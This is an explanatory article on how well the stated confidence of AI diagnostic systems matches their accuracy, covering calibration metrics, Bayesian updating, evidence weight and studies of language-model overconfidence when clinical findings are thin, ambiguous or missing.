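# Calibration of confidence in AI diagnostic systems under weak or ambiguous evidence

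## What confidence in a diagnosis means and how it is measured

A diagnostic AI system is software that proposes a diagnosis, or the probability of one, from patient information. Some systems classify scans, some answer written questions about a case, and some search a patient's record on their own. Many can also give a stated confidence, which is a probability or rating of how likely the answer is to be correct, such as "pneumonia, 85%". Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. When a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

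Confidence is hard to calibrate when evidence is weak. Evidence can be thin, missing findings that the diagnosis depends on. It can be ambiguous, fitting two or more diagnoses about equally well or containing findings that conflict. It can also be misleading, pointing towards a wrong diagnosis through chance, error or fabrication. A careful doctor who knows only that a patient has a cough and a fever holds back from naming a disease. Researchers have tested whether diagnostic software does the same, but mostly with exam questions, simulated cases and old records rather than with patients in care.

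### Systems and their evidence

Image analysis dominates the regulated market. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized by the end of 2025, and radiology accounted for 77.5% of the authorizations from 2023 to 2025. The count is a poor guide to diagnostic use because it includes software that plans radiation therapy and because, as Lee and Youn note, authorization does not mean a device has been adopted. An image classifier takes a picture as input and outputs a number for each category it learned in training. Its evidence is the picture, so a classifier that reads chest X-rays cannot take into account the patient's fever or travels unless its designers include those as inputs too.

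A large language model's evidence is the text in its prompt, such as a case description, notes or test results. A vision-language model can also use images. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave four vision-language models 94 quiz cases from a Korean ultrasound society. Each case included only a few images, the patient's age and sex, and a brief complaint or history, and the models could not ask for more information.

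An agent is a language model that can request information by calling software tools, then read the results and choose its next step. This suits hospital records because, as the review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) points out, the relevant facts are scattered across tables, free-text notes, medication lists and laboratory results. An agent's evidence is therefore whatever it has retrieved. In an example from *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), an agent was asked about disease in the upper right lung. It retrieved a radiology report that noted an opacity there, examined the X-ray with an imaging tool and answered pneumonia. The same model failed when it was given only a fixed set of information that lacked the critical evidence.

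*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turns 304 difficult published cases into interactive encounters. The agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which it can do only once. A second language model holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when the agent requests it. Microsoft's own agent, MAI-DxO, uses one language model to simulate a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding, and the panel commits to a diagnosis only if its certainty passes a threshold. Confidence therefore determines when such a system stops gathering evidence, and overconfidence can make it stop too early.

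MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly, compared with 20% for a group of generalist physicians. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes it as more than twice as accurate as general physicians. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that the result, by then peer-reviewed, came from controlled simulation. The simulation is more generous than a real record because when the agent orders a test that the published case never mentioned, the second model generates a made-up but plausible result, where a real record would have a gap.

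*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) sets a similar task with recorded hospital data. The agent can request an examination of a particular body part and must decide when it has enough evidence. The larger models reached 82–88% accuracy, and a small one reached 51.3%. A model could reach the same accuracy while reporting 99% confidence in every answer, so these figures don't show whether its confidence is well calibrated.

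Software that searches patient records is already in routine hospital use. One example is Scout, a tool at Duke University's health system that answers questions about one patient's chart and cites the record for each claim. It does not diagnose or recommend treatment. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 users ran 80,465 tasks in Scout over 11 months.

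A system's evidence state is the information it has about a case at a given moment, and this changes over the course of a patient's care. *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that researchers in Boston graded an OpenAI model on actual emergency department cases at three moments, from triage up to admission. The appropriate level of confidence can change between these moments, for example from 40% at triage to 90% at admission.

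A system may also be right to abstain, which means giving no diagnosis and instead saying "I don't know", asking for more information or referring the case to a person. Some users feel that their software lacks this option. "The software will never say that it doesn't know," a radiologist complained in an interview for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*.

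### Diagnosis as updating a probability

In medicine, the standard account of how confidence should follow evidence starts with the pre-test probability, which is the patient's chance of having the disease before a test. If the doctor knows nothing else about the patient, this roughly equals the prevalence of the disease. *Likelihood ratios*, a primer for clinicians, gives the example of open-angle glaucoma in south India, which affects about 2.5% of people over 40. A patient of that age at a general eye clinic there therefore has a pre-test probability of about 2.5%. A test result then raises or lowers this to the post-test probability.

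How far a test result shifts the probability of disease depends on the result's likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result in a person with the disease divided by its probability in a person without it. For a yes-or-no test, the ratio is calculated from sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), and a negative result has one of (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity.

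The sum is easiest in odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. *Bayes at the Bedside*, an article on a blood marker of multiple sclerosis activity, gives the rule in one line:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

A patient with a pre-test probability of 10% has pre-test odds of 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 0.111. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 3 triples the odds to 0.333. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 25%. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 20 would instead raise the odds to 2.22, a probability of 69%.

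Counting patients gives the same answer. Among 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease. If the first finding has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80% (a likelihood ratio of 3), it appears in 60 of those 100 and in 180 of the other 900. Of the 240 patients with the finding, 60 have the disease, or one in four.

The probability after a finding depends as much on the starting probability as on the finding itself. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the eye-clinic patient's probability from 2.5% to only 7%. Negative results are evidence too. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* gives the example of a test with likelihood ratios of 10.3 for a positive result and 0.3 for a negative one. From a starting probability of 10%, a positive result raises the probability to 53% and a negative result lowers it to 3%. A result with a ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged,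 and one with a ratio close to 1 hardly changes it.

A diagnostic system that gives a 90% probability of disease based only on the finding with the ratio of 3 is overconfident, even if this particular patient turns out to be ill. Giving 90% to all 240 patients with the finding implies that 216 of them have the disease, when 60 do. To justify 90% from a 10% start, the evidence would need a combined likelihood ratio of 81. If the two findings in the example are independent of each other among the ill and among the healthy, their ratios multiply to 60, which raises the patient's probability only to 87%.

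Doctors often depart from this scheme. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* observes that clinicians learn to estimate a pre-test probability and adjust it using a test's sensitivity and specificity, but that biases and mental shortcuts still lead them to estimates that are too high or too low. The rule is a standard for judging confidence, whether it comes from a doctor or an AI system.

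### Where the number comes from

Han and colleagues explain that a conventional classifier, such as an image classifier, gives an explicit probability for each class, and the highest of these can serve as its confidence. A language model produces text, and a statement like "the most likely diagnosis is sarcoidosis" contains no numerical probability, so researchers have to obtain one another way.

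Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking the model to report it. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, put medical exam questions to six models, then sent each answer back with an instruction to "rate the uncertainty of the proposed answer" from 0 to 100. Confusingly, 100 meant definitely certain. Han and colleagues requested the answer and the confidence in a single reply. Asking works with any model, including commercial ones whose internals are closed, and a doctor can read the result directly. But the number is itself generated text. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, a study of questions about medical images, caution that it may reflect both the model's uncertainty and its compliance with the instruction. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM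 Agents* (2026) adds that calibration shifts with the wording of the prompt.

Confidence can also be measured from token probabilities, which the model computes as it generates text. A language model picks each token, a word or piece of a word, from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, so on a multiple-choice question the probability of the letter B can stand for confidence in answer B. For longer answers, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several ways to combine the token probabilities, including the likelihood of the whole sequence and a version corrected for length. If a model splits its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", however, each phrase will look less likely than the diagnosis itself. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) points out that commercial interfaces may not expose the probabilities, and *Uncertainty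 Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that the training which turns a raw model into a helpful assistant may degrade their calibration. The subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* states a more basic objection: "next-word probability is not pre-test probability". A token probability describes what text is likely to come next, which need not match how often similar patients have the disease.

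Sampling measures confidence without using the model's internals. The researcher runs the same prompt many times, with the model's randomness switched on, and counts how often the answers agree. Han and colleagues ran each case 20 times and took the share of runs that gave the most common answer. That share doesn't reflect how the remaining answers are distributed. Five runs that give A, A, A, B, B and five that give A, A, A, B, C both score 60%, though the first set contains fewer different answers. So they also computed 1 − H ÷ log₂ k, where H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread, and k is the number of options. With five options, the two sets score 0.58 and 0.41.

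They also tried combining repeated sampling with asking the model for its confidence. If option A appears in 12 of 20 runs with an average stated confidence of 80%, and option B in 8 runs with 90%, A scores 12 × 80 ÷ 20 = 48 and B scores 36, so A becomes the final answer with a confidence of 48. For free-text answers, the researcher first has to group different wordings of the same diagnosis, as Byun and colleagues did. Agreement between runs measures only stability, because a model can give the same wrong diagnosis in all 20 runs.

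These methods can give different confidence values for the same answer. For a single case, a model might state 90% confidence when asked, assign a probability of 72% to the answer's token, and return that answer in 13 of 20 runs, or 65%. Nobody has settled which method to prefer, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* shows that the method that appears best can change with how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

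### Calibration, ranking and the scores

A confidence figure needs to be checked against outcomes over many cases, however it was produced. The table below shows such a check for ten invented patients. Systems A, B and C make the same ten diagnoses, five right and five wrong, and differ only in the confidence they assign.

| Case | Diagnosis right? | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
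| 1 | yes | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | yes | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | yes | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 4 | no | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | yes | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 6 | no | 85% | 20% | 50% |
| 7 | no | 85% | 20% | 50% |
| 8 | yes | 85% | 20% | 50% |
| 9 | no | 85% | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | no | 85% | 20% | 50% |
| Expected calibration error | | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

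Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, the researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

System A gives five answers with 95% confidence, of which 80% are right, and five with 85% confidence, of which 20% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.65, so its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is 0.40. System B's confidence equals its accuracy in both bins, so its ECE is 0.

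The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Confident errors raise the score sharply. For System A, the squared difference is (0.95 − 0)², or 0.90, in case 4, but only 0.0025 in case 1. The system in the earlier example that gave 90% to all 240 patients scores 0.61, whereas it would have scored 0.19 if it had given 25%, its actual accuracy. Definitions vary slightly between studies. Han and colleagues scored only whether the chosen answer was right, as the table does, and left out the probabilities of the other four options.

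AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination: how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Pair every right answer with every wrong one and count the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties worth half. There are 25 pairs here. System A orders 16 of them correctly, ties on 8 and gets 1 backwards, which makes 20 ÷ 25, or 0.80. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (Medical papers more often use AUROC for how well a test separates the ill from the healthy, so it pays to check which one an author means.)

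System A thus ranks its answers as well as System B does, but it is badly miscalibrated. A doctor could use its 95% and 85% ratings to decide which cases to look at again, but would be misled by taking either number at face value. System C gets half its answers right and always gives 50% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score penalizes both faults, so System C does worse on it than System B.

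Real models show the same split between calibration and ranking. Byun and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on medical image questions and found all of them overconfident. The most accurate was right 65.1% of the time, with an average confidence of 95.4%. They applied Platt scaling, which uses cases with known answers to fit a curve from raw confidence to corrected confidence. On closed questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, it cut the average ECE of the mid-sized models' stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038. AUROC did not change, because the curve adjusts the confidence values but keeps their order. One of those models had an AUROC of 0.522 both before and after the correction, so its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones barely more often than chance.

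Accuracy cannot replace either measure. In the exam-question study by Boie and colleagues, six models from 2024 and 2025 each answered 2,000 questions. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy, at 90.4%, but fifth in calibration, with an ECE of 0.094. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less accurate, at 88.6%, but had the lowest ECE, 0.060.

Expected calibration error (ECE) does not show whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. A system that gives 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time is underconfident, yet its ECE is 0.10. An ECE of 0.10 therefore does not imply confidently wrong advice in at least one decision in ten, as Boie and colleagues take it to. ECE is also unreliable when a model gives nearly every answer a confidence close to 100%, because most bins are then almost empty and their accuracies are mostly noise. For this reason, Byun and colleagues prefer adaptive calibration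 error, a variant that puts equal numbers of answers in each bin. Finally, ECE is an average, so a system can have a low ECE and still be heavily overconfident when the evidence is weak.

### Why it matters in the clinic

Miscalibration can do harm whether a system is overconfident or underconfident. Byun and colleagues give the example of an overconfident system that shows 90% beside a wrong diagnosis, leading a clinician to skip a laboratory test or delay the right treatment. Wrong advice does seem to impair doctors' performance. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians performed worse after incorrect AI advice in nine of ten studies. It is less clear whether the displayed confidence itself influences them. In a breast cancer experiment, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision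 Support Systems* (2025), a low confidence score made participants less likely to agree with the system and slower to reach a diagnosis, while a high score had no significant effect on either. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, pathologists agreed with one another more closely when they had the model's help, but only on its high-confidence predictions. If low scores do lead doctors to discount advice, an underconfident system would lead them to reject more correct answers, and they already reject many. Endoscopists in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were wrong when the system was right switched to its answer only about one time in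 ten.

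## Why good average calibration can hide overconfidence on weak evidence

A doctor may be 50% confident in a diagnosis because she knows almost nothing about the patient, or because she has run every test and the results cancel out. If half of the patients in each situation have the disease, 50% is well calibrated in both. Assessing a diagnosis therefore means asking both how probable it is and how much evidence that probability rests on.

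### Probability and weight

In *A Treatise on Probability*, John Maynard Keynes (1921) called the amount of relevant evidence behind a conclusion its weight. New relevant evidence can raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but it always adds weight. Keynes's example is a pair of urns, one with equal numbers of white and black balls and the other with an unknown mix. The chance of drawing a white ball is 50% for either urn, but the figure for the known urn has more weight. If someone draws a white ball and puts it back, the chance of drawing white again stays at 50% for the known urn but rises to 67% for the unknown one, assuming every mix was equally likely at the start.

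Suppose two patients visit a clinic where half of the people with their complaint have the disease. The first has had no tests, so her probability is 50%. The second has had six independent tests. Three results had a likelihood ratio of 4 and three had a ratio of 0.25. These multiply to 1, so his probability is also 50%. A new result with a ratio of 4 would raise either patient's probability to 80%. The patients differ in that the six tests could still settle the first patient's diagnosis but have already failed to settle the second's.

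Keynes described the distinction metaphorically, with weight measuring the sum of the favourable and unfavourable evidence and probability measuring the difference. The second patient's results double the odds six times and halve them six times, which gives a sum of 12 and a difference of 0. For the first patient, both figures are 0. Keynes did not propose such a scale. He thought people can compare weights only in some cases, such as when one body of evidence contains all of the other. A history plus an X-ray has more weight than the history alone, but there may be no answer to whether it has more weight than a history plus a physical examination.

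Keynes also doubted that weight had much practical significance. Gathering more evidence before acting seems sensible only until the gain is no longer worth the effort, and he found no clear principle for deciding when to stop. He called this "a very confusing problem". A diagnostic agent that orders its own tests has to solve a version of this problem for every patient.

Machine learning researchers make a related distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself. More information can reduce only the epistemic part. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no extra context would improve on a 50% forecast. Uncertainty about the untested patient is largely epistemic, while uncertainty about the tested patient looks aleatoric but would count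 as epistemic if someone invented a seventh test that separated the ill from the healthy. This is why *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the distinction is unambiguous only within a given model of the problem.

Researchers disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers apply uncertainty terms to language model agents, describes one definition in which epistemic uncertainty is disagreement among the possible models, and another in which it shrinks as fewer models remain possible. A doctor who has narrowed a case to two diseases that predict opposite biopsy results would have high epistemic uncertainty under the first definition and low epistemic uncertainty under the second.

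The distinction still helps a system choose what to do next. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, an agent should ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, and should look up a missing fact or defer. In diagnosis, the choice depends on whether the system could obtain evidence that would change its answer.

### One patient, three kinds of weak evidence

Evidential weakness is the shortfall between the available evidence and what a confident diagnosis would need. It takes different forms, which a single patient can illustrate. She has been tired for two months, and the cause is celiac disease, an autoimmune condition that stops her gut from absorbing iron. Suppose that 10% of such patients at her clinic have celiac disease, and that a blood test for celiac antibodies detects 90% of cases and is negative in 95% of people without the disease. (All the numbers are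 invented.)

In the thin version, the record contains only her tiredness. Celiac disease has a 10% probability, and the remaining 90% is spread over dozens of other causes. A system could reasonably be 90% confident that she does not have celiac disease, but it could not be confident in any particular diagnosis. The remedy is to order the blood test.

In the ambiguous version, the antibody test is positive, which multiplies the odds of celiac disease by 18. But the patient also has heavy periods, which could explain low iron without celiac disease. If that finding halves the odds, the two findings together multiply them by 9, and the probability is 50%. The record holds much more evidence than in the thin version, but the diagnosis is still uncertain. Repeating the same questions will not help much, and she needs a test that can distinguish between the two explanations, such as a biopsy of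 the small intestine.

In the misleading version, the laboratory has swapped her sample with someone else's, and the antibody test comes back negative. The probability of celiac disease falls to about 1%. Nothing in the record shows the mistake, so a careful doctor who read it would be confidently wrong too. Considering the weight of the evidence would not help, because by Keynes's definition the false result adds to it.

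A confident mistake in the misleading version does not by itself prove overconfidence. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have celiac disease, and the test misses 10 of them even when the laboratory makes no errors. It also gives a negative result to 855 of the 900 without the disease, so 865 patients test negative. A system that tells each of these 865 that they are 99% likely to be free of the disease is well calibrated, even though 10 of them have it. It becomes overconfident if swapped samples or false entries make such mistakes more common than about 1 in 100.

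### Evidence-state calibration

Researchers can check whether a system's confidence fits the evidence by showing it the same case with different findings included. For each version of a case, *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) defines success as the probability that the model's answer is correct, and estimates it by sampling ten answers and counting how many are right. Whether evidence is sufficient therefore depends on the model as well as the patient. On the same test set of exam-based cases, with findings withheld in many of the versions, average success was 44% for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and 71% for the much larger Kimi K2.6.

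Evidence-state calibration sets two criteria:

- **Calibration:** across all evidence states that receive the same confidence, average success equals that confidence.
- **Evidence sensitivity:** between any two evidence states of the same case, confidence changes by about as much as success does.

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time with full evidence and 30% of the time with the history alone, but reports 60% confidence in both cases. With 100 patients of each kind, it is right 90 + 30 = 120 times out of 200, or 60%. Over all 200 patients it is therefore perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0, even though it is 30 points underconfident with full evidence and 30 points overconfident with the history alone.

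Li and colleagues prove that the mean squared gap between confidence and success always splits into two parts:

mean (confidence − success)² = between-problem error + within-problem error

For each case, the between-problem error is the squared difference between average confidence and average success across its evidence states. The within-problem error is the variance of the gap between confidence and success across the same states. Both errors are then averaged over cases, with more weight for cases that have more states. The proof uses the fact that the mean of a set of squared numbers equals the square of their mean plus their variance. The variance also equals half the mean squared difference between the gaps over all ordered pairs of states, so the within-problem error measures failures of evidence sensitivity.

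In the example, the gaps are −0.30 with full evidence and +0.30 with the history alone. Each squared gap is 0.09, so the total error is 0.09. Average confidence and average success are both 60%, so the between-problem error is 0 and the full 0.09 is within the problem. Counting by pairs gives the same result. Success differs by 0.60 between the two states while confidence stays the same, so each of the two orderings contributes 0.60² = 0.36. Pairing a state with itself contributes 0. The sum is 0.72, and dividing it by 2 × 2² gives 0.09.

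Other confidence values for the same system show how the two parts move separately:

| Confidence, full evidence (right 90%) | Confidence, history alone (right 30%) | Between-problem error | Within-problem error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 40% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A system that gives the same confidence in both states has a within-problem error of at least 0.09, the variance in success rate between the two states. A system that gives 100% and 40% is 10 points too confident in each state, but its confidence changes by the right amount between them. The ordinary Brier score is 0.24 for the constant 60% and 0.15 for the ideal 90% and 30%, but it doesn't show where the extra 0.09 comes from.

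Calibration does not guarantee a low between-problem error either. A system is also calibrated on average if it gives 60% both to an easy case it gets right 90% of the time and to a hard case it gets right 30% of the time. In this example, the entire error of 0.09 is between problems. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls the general phenomenon "grouping loss" and constructs a classifier that is calibrated and as accurate as possible, yet gives every individual a score that differs from the true probability. Li and colleagues separate out the part of the error that arises when the patient stays the same and the evidence changes.

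A case from Li and colleagues shows this overconfidence in a real model. A two-day-old boy is vomiting bile, has a swollen abdomen and has not passed his first stool. He has Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray shows an obstruction but not its cause, which only a biopsy can confirm. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to choose between answering and seeking more information, and its confidence was the probability it assigned to answering. With the history alone, it was right in 2 of 10 attempts, with 96% confidence. Adding the X-ray raised its success to 4 in 10 and its confidence to 99%. Adding the biopsy brought both to 100%. Across the five evidence states reported for this boy, the mean squared error of the model's confidence works out to 0.25, of which 0.15 comes from confidence that is too high on average and 0.10 from its failure to follow the evidence.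 Li and colleagues chose the case as an illustration to introduce SuffiCE, a training method meant to correct the problem.

Their definition works better for thin evidence than for misleading evidence. It measures success against the true diagnosis, which is available to the researchers but not to the model. A model given the tired patient's swapped blood result might be wrong in all ten attempts. Its success rate, and therefore its ideal confidence, would be 0, even though nothing in the record could justify confidence that low.

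### Why complete exam questions miss the problem

Studies of the confidence that AI models report in their medical answers have mostly used complete exam questions. Models released before 2025 were barely more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such models on 655 licensing exam questions, each in its original form and two rewordings. Mean confidence was 76.1% for correct answers and 74.4% for incorrect ones. Less accurate models tended to be more confident. For example, Qwen2-7B averaged 76% confidence with 46% accuracy, while GPT-4o averaged 63% confidence with 74% accuracy. These results are now mostly of historical interest.

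Some models from 2025 were much better calibrated. *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams* (Diniz, Yokoe and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 702 orthopaedic questions in June 2025 and measured calibration on 400 of them. Claude Opus 4 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.023, compared with 0.214 for the older GPT-4. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate, at 93.6%, but had an ECE of 0.181. A model that is wrong 6.4% of the time can overstate its accuracy by at most 0.064 on average, so o3 was mainly underconfident, unless it did far worse on the 400 questions than on the full set.

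GPT-5 looked more confident than it should have been in a small test from August 2025. Jaworski, Dolata and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o*, gave it 120 questions from a Polish gastroenterology exam. It got 86.7% right and rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 107 answers. Its rare lower ratings did carry information. In the question-by-question results, GPT-5 was right on 58 of the 63 answers it rated 10 and 39 of the 44 it rated 9, but on only 7 of the 13 it rated 7 or 8. The exam board later excluded two questions over doubts about their clarity. GPT-5 had rated its confidence at 10 on one and 8 on the other.

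The exam study by Boie and colleagues shows how a pooled figure can hide a weakness. Averaged over their six models, the ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. They recommend that researchers report calibration for each specialty, which would expose a system that is overconfident about particular subjects. However, it would miss a system that is overconfident in every subject when test results are missing, because the questions in every specialty include the information the examiner thought a candidate needed.

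These studies measure each question in only one evidence state. A single state has no variance, so the within-problem error in the decomposition is zero by construction. The Hirschsprung case comes from an exam question. When Qwen3.5-9B sees the whole question, its confidence and success rate are both 100%, so it appears perfectly calibrated.

Correcting confidence only on complete cases can increase total error. The earlier system, which gives 60% in both states, is right 90% of the time on complete cases. A developer who tests it only on those cases concludes that it is underconfident and raises its confidence to 90%. Its calibration on complete cases is now perfect. But it also gives 90% with the history alone, where it is still right only 30% of the time, so its total error doubles from 0.09 to 0.18.

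Average calibration is easy to correct. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) studied the probabilities that two small language models assigned to the options in exam questions. Adjusting a single parameter, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, removed 82% to 93% of the expected calibration error (ECE). A low ECE after such an adjustment is weak evidence that a model will be less confident when findings are missing.

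Complete cases differ in difficulty, so a model can learn from them which cases are hard, but this only partly carries over to cases with missing evidence. Li and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3.5-9B to estimate its success from complete cases alone and another from cases with different evidence available. They then correlated changes in confidence with changes in success as evidence was added. On hospital cases, the correlation was 0.25 for the first version and 0.39 for the second. On exam-based cases, the gap was smaller (0.55 against 0.63).

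The scoping review *Large language models in healthcare* found that only a minority of studies of medical language models measured calibration. It warns that benchmark scores give little information about calibration when clinical data are incomplete, noisy or contradictory. To test calibration under these conditions, researchers have to remove findings from a case and ask the model again.

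## Confidence when findings are missing

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models become less confident when a case is uncertain or incomplete. They asked five models to answer 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and to say how confident they were in each answer. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

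In Tahermazandarani and colleagues' first experiment, each question appeared in four versions: the original and three with an added note, ranging from "Some clinical details may be incomplete" to a warning that the information might not support a definite diagnosis. The notes had little effect. With the strongest warning, GPT-5 was 83.6% accurate and 79.8% confident, compared with 82.8% and 80.9% without it. Across the five models, the strongest warning lowered average confidence by only 1 to 4 points. Because the notes left every finding in place and accuracy hardly changed (although the paper's abstract says that it degraded), confidence that followed a model's chance of being right would also have changed little. The researchers instead interpret the result as a failure to respond to uncertainty.

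Their second experiment replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Choosing that option counted as both abstaining and answering correctly. A confident error is a wrong answer given with at least 80% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy, original question | Abstained, right option deleted | Confidence, original question | Confidence, right option deleted | Confident errors, right option deleted |
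|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 80.9% | 69.1% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 90.9% | 86.3% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 36.8% | 90.1% | 87.1% | 42.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 15.6% | 90.8% | 97.0% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 98.7% | 99.8% | 76.0% |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 64 points, but its confidence fell by only 12. GPT-4o abstained twice as often as GPT-5, yet 69% of its wrong answers came with at least 80% confidence, compared with 23% of GPT-5's. Willingness to abstain and well-judged confidence are therefore separate abilities. The LLaMA figures should be treated with caution because the paper reports a lower share of wrong answers for that model (79.8%) than of confident wrong answers. Confidence also varied with how it was measured. Mistral-7B's stated confidence averaged 99.8%, while the token probabilities of its chosen answers averaged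 65.7%.

This second experiment doesn't remove any patient findings either. The correct answer is missing from the list, but the question still contains everything a candidate needs to work it out. A candidate who knew the answer would want to tick "none of the above", and might reasonably reject the claim that the information is insufficient. The low abstention rates show that models tend to choose a listed answer when every listed answer is wrong, but not how a model would react to a missing biopsy. The Hirschsprung case comes closer to that situation because Li and colleagues withheld the biopsy.

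### What the 80% failure rate counts

A case can also start out incomplete and fill in gradually, as in a clinic. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, took 29 such cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference, and ran each three times through 21 models. The models had to give a differential diagnosis (the list of diseases that could explain the findings so far), choose tests, name a final diagnosis and plan the treatment. Failure rates often exceeded 80% for the differential diagnosis and were lowest for the final diagnosis.

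The failure rate is the share of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly. These questions ask for every option that applies, and a model gets credit only if it includes all the right diseases and no wrong ones. If the answer key lists appendicitis, ectopic pregnancy, ovarian torsion and a kidney stone, a model that names only the first three fails, even if the patient turns out to have appendicitis. A model that names all four and adds a fifth also fails. The rate therefore doesn't measure misdiagnosis, although Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported it as chatbots misdiagnosing over 80% of early cases.

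Requiring a model to judge every disease in a question correctly turns moderate accuracy into a high failure rate. If a question lists six diseases and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right on 0.75⁶, or about 18%, of questions and fails the other 82%. These numbers are invented but not far from the real ones. The health website Peter Attia MD reports that the models scored about 75% on differential diagnosis with partial credit.

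Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, while doctors keep several possibilities open. The failure rate can't establish this, because a model fails whether it lists too many diseases or too few. Comparing early and late questions also doesn't isolate the effect of missing information. A differential diagnosis has several right answers and a final diagnosis usually has one, so the early questions would be harder to get fully right even if the model had the same facts for both.

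Nobody asked the models how confident they were, so the results don't directly measure calibration. They do give reason to expect models to be less accurate early in a case, so their confidence should be lower then too. Asking the models for a confidence estimate at each stage would test whether it is.

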